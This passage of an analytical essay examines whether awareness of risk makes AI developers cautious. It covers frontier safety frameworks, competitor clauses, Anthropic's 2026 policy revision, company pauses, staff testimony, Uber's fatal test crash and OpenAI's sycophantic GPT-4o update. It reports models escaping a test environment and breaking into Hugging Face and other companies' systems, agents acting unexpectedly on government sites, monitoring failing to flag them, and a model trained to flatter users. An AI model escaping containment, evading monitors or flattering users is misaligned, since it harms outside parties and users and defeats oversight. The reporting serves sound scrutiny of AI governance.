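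The public also gets some results late. OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that this was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card the following month. When a card is late, outsiders can't question the tests until people are already using the model, even if the company ran those tests before release.

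Some model cards have become much more detailed. Anthropic's card for Claude 3 in March 2024 had about 40 pages, and its card for Claude 4 in May 2025 had about 120. The extra pages are useful to outsiders, though the cards may have grown partly because more capable models can go wrong in more ways.

### Clauses about less careful rivals

Several frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found this idea, stated or implied, at six of the 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the most detail.

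| Policy | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
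| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it adds no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

Other companies are vaguer. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* states that some measures protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Meta's most serious category covers a catastrophe that "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this would exclude a Meta model if a rival's model could cause the same catastrophe, but Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

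The reasoning behind these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if a dangerous user can use another company's system instead. Suppose criminals send 500 dangerous requests to a company whose filter blocks 90% of them, and a rival has no filter. If all 450 blocked requests are then sent to the rival, the filter prevents nothing. If only 300 are, removing the filter would allow 150 harmful answers that it now prevents.

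Williams and colleagues doubt that everyone would switch. Some users won't know that the rival's model is more permissive, or will find it hard to use. Others could combine two models with different strengths. The argument also fails for accidents, since more people using unsafe models means more accidents. If each of two unsafe models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

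A company would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work. Companies struggle to measure either for their own models, and they keep some of their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to underestimate a rival's safeguards, because that gives it permission to weaken its own.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but that limit drops whenever the rival becomes less protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Williams and colleagues add that a developer that installs a safeguard against a known risk and later weakens it will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

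### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, although a clause about rivals made the commitment conditional.

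Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared it with the earlier versions:

- **The pause.** Anthropic removed the language that implied it would stop if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.
- **Stronger security.** Protection against the theft of a model by hackers working for a government became a recommendation for the whole industry.
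- **AI that does AI research.** Anthropic used to promise a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It dropped that promise and kept only a higher threshold, a model that could squeeze two years of past AI progress into one.
- **Existing safeguards.** Anthropic kept its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on what goes into and comes out of its models.
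- **New documents.** It promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which are not binding.

Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". The company also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive safeguard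 or a pause.

Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for weakening the commitment, but it was not the only reason. Meeting the security standards is partly a matter of ability, because a developer cannot meet an impossible standard, however willing it is. Anthropic also acted in advance, saying that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and reckless ones take over, "has not yet arisen".

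In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if its safeguards aren't good enough, but only in two situations: when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has the risk under control. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when the race models predict the strongest pressure to cut safety. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and that month's version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained an appendix on competitors.

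The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund thought the change made the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their policies. They also said Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes only collective action will work. They still came to see the change as better than leaving in place a promise the company would probably not have honoured, partly because the new risk reports also cover some models it uses only internally.

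The old policy had also produced safeguards. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet its own standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but it suggests how awareness can lead to action. A company writes down in advance what it will do about a danger, and staff can then treat the safeguard as a condition of launching. The new list of goals is meant to work the same way, though Anthropic admits that work towards them can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

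### Grades for the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These grades predate Anthropic's revision of its framework.

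A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between that best practice and the median was widest for governance, meaning who decides, who can object and who checks:

| Area | Best practice among the 12 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

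Low scores for analysing risks may reflect a lack of ability, because nobody yet has good methods for predicting what future models will do. This explanation is weaker for governance, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A lack of motivation probably explains more of the low governance scores, although some of these companies are young and may not have made such appointments yet.

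Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment appeared in the document, and they warn that this may not match what companies do. A company would score well for written promises it ignored and badly if its good practices were unwritten. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

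The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, has a wider scope. Stelling and colleagues say it covers 33 indicators in six domains, including safety practices outside the frameworks. A company can therefore rank differently on the two assessments, because the index measures more than written policy.

### Safeguards that were switched off

In September 2026 Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that inside AI companies "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on some models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) connects his remark with incidents the companies had admitted. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test. Anthropic's models hacked three companies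 during tests run without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

Developers have good reason to turn off some safeguards during testing. A model that refuses to help with hacking will seem harmless in a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI's framework calls for testing versions that almost never refuse. But removing refusals makes it more important to confine the model and monitor what it does. The monitoring OpenAI had running failed to flag the agents' behaviour.

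Companies' safety frameworks paid less attention to internal use of models than to public release. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards against misuse before it released a model outside the company at the "High" level of danger. For internal use, the framework called for some security controls at that level and, for large-scale use of models skilled at hacking, protection against a model acting on its own. A reader could have wrongly assumed that the public product's safeguards also applied when the company used the model internally.

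OpenAI added safeguards after its models attacked someone else's systems. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described a combination of sandboxing, monitoring and measures that block harmful actions. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. By accepting this overhead, OpenAI showed that it does not always put cost first, but it did so only after the attack.

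OpenAI was also rewriting its framework as Astra approached the "Critical" level. The 2025 version required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the text before any model reached it. OpenAI therefore had to rewrite the framework to continue development. Whether the rewrite strengthened or loosened the rule depends on how demanding the new safeguards are.

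Carrying out a policy also takes staff and computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to this and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI later moved the team's work to other parts of the company. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

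### Embedded evaluators and disclosure laws

In late 2026 outsiders became better able to check such claims. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto a report. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

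An evaluator inside the company could find out whether monitoring is running during a test, which someone reading a system card cannot do. This access goes beyond Anthropic's February policy, which required outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a highly capable model and was heavily redacted. Both companies accepted the evaluators while competing hard with each other, so commercial pressure evidently did not prevent these arrangements. But the companies invited the evaluators and could presumably end their access.

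State laws make some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours.

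California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. In the worked example of one developer's choice, a week's delay cost $6 million, so a single fine would not have changed the decision, even if it were certain. Penalising broken promises also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. Minimum standards or outside audits would help prevent this. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

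## Staff testimony and company decisions to delay

Frontier companies are a hard test of whether awareness of risk is enough to make developers cautious. Many of their staff have studied the dangers of AI for years, but the companies also compete hard for customers and investors. If awareness were enough, they would hold back whenever a model looked too dangerous, even if that meant losing customers or investors. Employees can describe decisions that the companies leave out of system cards. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed work on new models, so outsiders can compare employees' warnings with what the companies did.

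### Warnings from inside

An earlier report that the US government commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI found that workers at some leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). Two months later, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team that the company had promised a large share of its computing power. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get that computing power, as Fortune's sources also said.

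In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). This is a milder demand than a slowdown, and a company can agree to it without delaying anything. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the companies themselves signed a letter to governments making much the same request.

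Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a public statement, he said that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were trapped in a race to be first.

Two Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

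In October, David Robinson, who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years, called its culture "broken" in an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to News Radio 830 KHVH's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he argued that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry and that AI companies need standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

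The broadest claim came in November, when Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. This last view is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark about senior staff, unless he meant senior researchers or was describing only Anthropic.

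OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

### OpenAI's pauses

By then OpenAI had already paused some of its work several times. Its own statements confirm the pauses in July and August. The August statements were *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and a later post on pacing model development. The Associated Press quoted a company statement about the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

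| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | A more limited and secure way of running code, fairly soon |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Signs that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability | Work that met the rules |
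| August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The attack, Astra's abilities and rapid research progress | Smaller-scale training, while the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Late September | Training of its latest models | Agents' unexpected actions on US government websites | Product launches, including a personal assistant |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for completing tasks. This method has driven much of the recent progress in AI, so a developer that stops using it gives up a major source of improvement. OpenAI said its new security rules had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. thezvi quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the company had also moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring.

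The August pauses are some of the best evidence that awareness of risk can lead to action at a frontier company. OpenAI had published its safety framework in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the "Critical" level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed development when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, as the framework required. It did so before further tests had confirmed the result.

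OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to pause. 刘 (2026) wrote in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Its second-quarter revenue had risen to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. If commercial pressure simply made developers move faster, we would expect a company in this position to speed up.

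But the pauses set OpenAI back less than they might have. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Astra was on the market by 9 September, about a month after the first restrictions on it. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training another model, significantly more powerful than Astra, but does not say whether this was the training run that OpenAI had paused.

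Three of the pauses followed an attack or an unexpected action by OpenAI's own models. General awareness that such things could happen had not been enough to prompt them. 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do. It had not used them in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack because it had underestimated the model. Staff may have seen more than their leaders did. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

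These two accounts imply different remedies. If OpenAI misjudged the model, better tests of its abilities might have prevented the attack. If executives heard the warnings and dismissed them, the people who gave those warnings needed more authority. Both accounts could be true, since the executives may have heard the warnings but not believed them.

Anthropic's response in August complicates Coxon's comparison of the two companies. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it had no need to pause its most capable models as long as its safety measures held. Nolan writes that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated its own models' intrusions, so the companies' responses may have differed only in degree. Still, OpenAI, which Coxon considered less aware of the danger, announced the larger pause that month. This may be because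 Anthropic already had better safeguards, or because OpenAI had more to repair after a more notorious incident.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the text leaves room for future laws and that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

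Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord might lead to more safety work but, as in Gan's model, it does nothing to slow the race. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

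The accord therefore did little about what makes each company reluctant to stop alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had raised this problem with his staff earlier in September, when he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the later stages build on it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

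Delaying a model could be expensive. 刘 reports that Anthropic's sales had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. If the next model would raise that rate by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $750 million in revenue (0.1 × $65 billion × 6/52). The cost may be much smaller if the company makes up the time later. Anthropic was also a listed company by the end of July, so its managers had to answer to shareholders.

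The benefit may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used for his calibration, modelled the delay to pretraining and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's rivals keep working during the delay, and Anthropic itself continues smaller-scale research and can use the results when training starts.

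A delay can achieve more than days of postponement, however. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the risk to people from theft falls even if the model arrives almost as soon. The estimate also comes from a group whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a far larger slowdown. His view doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it depends on assumptions about how much progress comes from new training runs and how much from research between them.

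### Racing because the danger is real

A developer can also keep racing because it is aware of the risks. According to Coxon, the reasoning at Anthropic is that no rival will act as responsibly, so the company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Anthropic made a related argument when it weakened its pause commitment in February.

Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of disaster if it won the AI race, and a careless rival would run a 30% risk. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 20%. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 30%, so staying in removes 10 percentage points of risk. If the danger turns out to be twice as great, with risks of 20% and 60%, staying in lowers the overall risk from 60% to 40%, a reduction of 20 points. By this reasoning, a developer that discovers AI is more dangerous than it thought has a stronger reason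 to stay in the race, although people usually expect awareness of risk to have the opposite effect.

The result changes if the careful company's presence makes both companies hurry. If the careful company's risk rises to 20% and the careless one's to 40%, the overall risk is 30%, the same as if the careful company had never competed. Staying also reduces the risk less when there are more careless rivals. In the original example, a careful company with four equally strong careless rivals would lower the risk only from 30% to 26%.

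A second argument for staying is that safety research needs powerful models. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope more capable AI will work out how to make its successors safe. Accepting this argument for working at the frontier doesn't require defending the current speed. Pachocki has made the argument, but he also considers a race towards self-improving AI risky and favours voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company.

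Critics object to both arguments. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, says in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) that he doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely and that employees who help to scale it "are doing something wrong". He wants the top companies to stop using their computing power to improve models. Coxon asked researchers whether they should accept the work because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. Companies can easily replace one researcher who leaves, but would find it much harder to replace hundreds who refused at once.

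Every company can also believe that it is the most careful, but at most one can be right. The belief is convenient because it justifies continuing to build, which is also what the desire for profit favors. Marks named both commercial pressure and fear of careless rivals as reasons companies keep building, and a company's own staff may find it hard to tell which matters more.

Some evidence could help distinguish a company that races only because its rivals are careless from one that wants profit. The first should slow down once it has a clear lead, whereas the second would keep going to extend it. Outside testers could check whether the supposedly careful company's models are safer. Anthropic's record is mixed, since its models also broke into three companies during tests. Researchers could also look at how rivals react. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of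 Anthropic's, which supports the case for staying in the race. If they brought launches forward every time Anthropic released a stronger model, that would count against it.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

Staff testimony is most useful when it describes past events. An employee can know whether a manager turned down a request for monitoring, and an email or a second witness can confirm it. Most of the public testimony of 2026 is less specific. Calling a culture "broken", for example, is a judgement, and another employee could look at the same events and disagree.

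Access helps less with forecasts of catastrophe. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% with a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers typically gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked about losing control of AI. Most people outside Anthropic could therefore have reached an estimate like Hubinger's without seeing its unreleased models. Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan for superintelligence is stronger evidence, because he is in a position to know.

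The witnesses are not a random sample. People who resign in public are probably more worried than those who stay, and staff who disagree with them have little reason to talk to a reporter. The 1,300 signatures show that concern goes well beyond a few people who quit, but nobody can calculate a percentage without knowing how many employees saw the letter. Mills's two dozen sources don't show how many employees "many" means, and because they are anonymous, readers can't tell how many of them worked directly with the models. The testimony can also understate concern, since surveys suggest that some AI workers keep quiet for fear of losing their careers or equity.

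Hubinger and Marks confirmed the criticisms under their own names while still working at Anthropic, which is unusual and makes their statements more credible. However, they may have risked less than staff elsewhere would have, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about safety.

### Warnings that serve the company

Companies can also benefit commercially from warning about AI's dangers. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American companies are issuing warnings just as cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download cut into their commercial advantage. Strict rules on such models would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Describing a product as dangerously powerful may also make it sound impressive to investors.

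Basu reports that the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies must disclose their risks to investors before going public, so the warning is weak evidence of whether its writers wanted to impress anyone or were just following the law.

Companies can also have hidden motives for delaying. 刘 reports that some commentators suspected OpenAI of using safety as an excuse for a disappointing training run, which outsiders could not tell apart from a real safety pause. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and pausing training could free some chips for paying customers. Altman said on 29 September that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety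 decisions", but Nolan had reported almost three weeks earlier that the sale was already slipping towards the next year.

A company's warnings can be true even if it profits from them. Its support for rules that mainly burden competitors is weak evidence that it believes them. Halting its own training is better evidence, especially if an embedded evaluator can confirm what stopped, how the company used the computing power during the halt, and which safeguards were in place when training resumed.

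## Four cases in which the developers' knowledge is on record

A warning from staff is stronger evidence when dated documents show what the company knew before it decided. Such documents exist for an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a flattering version of ChatGPT, Meta's chatbots for teenagers, and Anthropic's added protection against biological weapons. They vary in quality. Federal investigators examined Uber's data and interviewed its staff. A state obtained Meta's internal messages for a lawsuit and chose which ones to quote. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own accounts.

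### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

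The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching several times. With each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

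The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely. By then hard braking could not, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

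| Safeguard | Before the crash | Uber's reason | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off in self-driving mode | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not choose between two sets of commands | On |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed by a second, and never used just to soften an impact | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres | No delay, and used to soften impacts |
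| Second operator | Removed in autumn 2017 | A new tablet had simplified the work, and Uber could run more cars | Restored |

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber had switched the system off because of two real engineering problems, and Volvo agreed that its system was incompatible with Uber's. But Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash, by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on which system should take priority. It could have done that work before testing on public roads.

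A second operator would have required no new engineering. Uber had used two operators per car until a few months before the crash, and Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

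Uber knew much about these hazards. It trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Yet the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. Uber may have seen phone use as individual misconduct when it was a predictable result of the job. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, so nobody was specifically responsible for recognising this pattern.

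### Warnings and pressure at Uber

Some employees objected when Uber went from two operators to one in its self-driving cars, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that a safety driver also emailed concerns to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit.

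On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller sent a more detailed warning to Meyhofer, other executives and company lawyers, writing that the cars were "routinely in accidents". According to BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he complained that managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks, and he recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%. He also wanted the second operator back, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

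Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, which would be about 14 incidents that month. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents in the year and a half before Herzberg's death, most of them caused by other vehicles hitting Uber's. The two counts may cover different things, because the NTSB included only cars in self-driving mode and Miller blamed operators as well as the technology. Miller wrote the email while he was at Uber, and by the time it leaked he was working for a start-up run by a man Uber had fired.

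Uber had only five days to respond. Miller got no direct reply before he left, though road.cc reports that someone apparently told him the company would look into the situation. The objections to using a single operator are stronger evidence against Uber because its managers had about five months to act on them.

Commercial pressure influenced the decision to use one operator. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it increase the number of test cars, and employees told Business Insider that two drivers could log twice as many miles in separate cars. Morris adds that Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, was posting huge losses, and hoped to sell shares to the public.

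The evidence that Uber weakened the braking because of an upcoming demonstration is less solid. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort cite employees and internal documents as showing that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April. Morris confirms that Khosrowshahi had planned to visit Phoenix that month, but not why engineers changed the braking. According to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi and Meyhofer disputed the investigation in front of staff, although Khosrowshahi also admitted, "We have screwed up". The technical explanation and the story about the ride could both be true, because a car that brakes for imaginary obstacles is hard to test and makes a poor demonstration.

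Uber later reported that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. If the delay was necessary at 45 mph, Uber could have tested at lower speeds until the delay was no longer needed.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Its findings support the claim about commercial pressure as it applies to the second operator. The evidence on awareness is mixed, since Uber knew about the phones and the jaywalkers but had not grasped how dangerous they were together.

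### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

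The update added a reward to the model's reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree with them. OpenAI believes that this change and others, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI knew about the general danger of sycophancy. Staff had been discussing it in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

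The other evidence supported a launch. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the new version.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Lack of ability can't have been the main reason, because researchers at Anthropic had published ways to measure sycophancy in 2023 and OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI could also have kept the old version while it investigated the testers' doubts.

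An A/B test is a poor way to find this kind of harm. Suppose an update pleases most people but pushes one user in 10,000 towards a dangerous decision. A trial with 20,000 users would include about two such people, and both might click thumbs-up. In April 2025 OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, so the same rate would affect 50,000 people.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. It kept at least the promise to test for sycophancy, since the GPT-5 system card it published that August included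 results of those tests.

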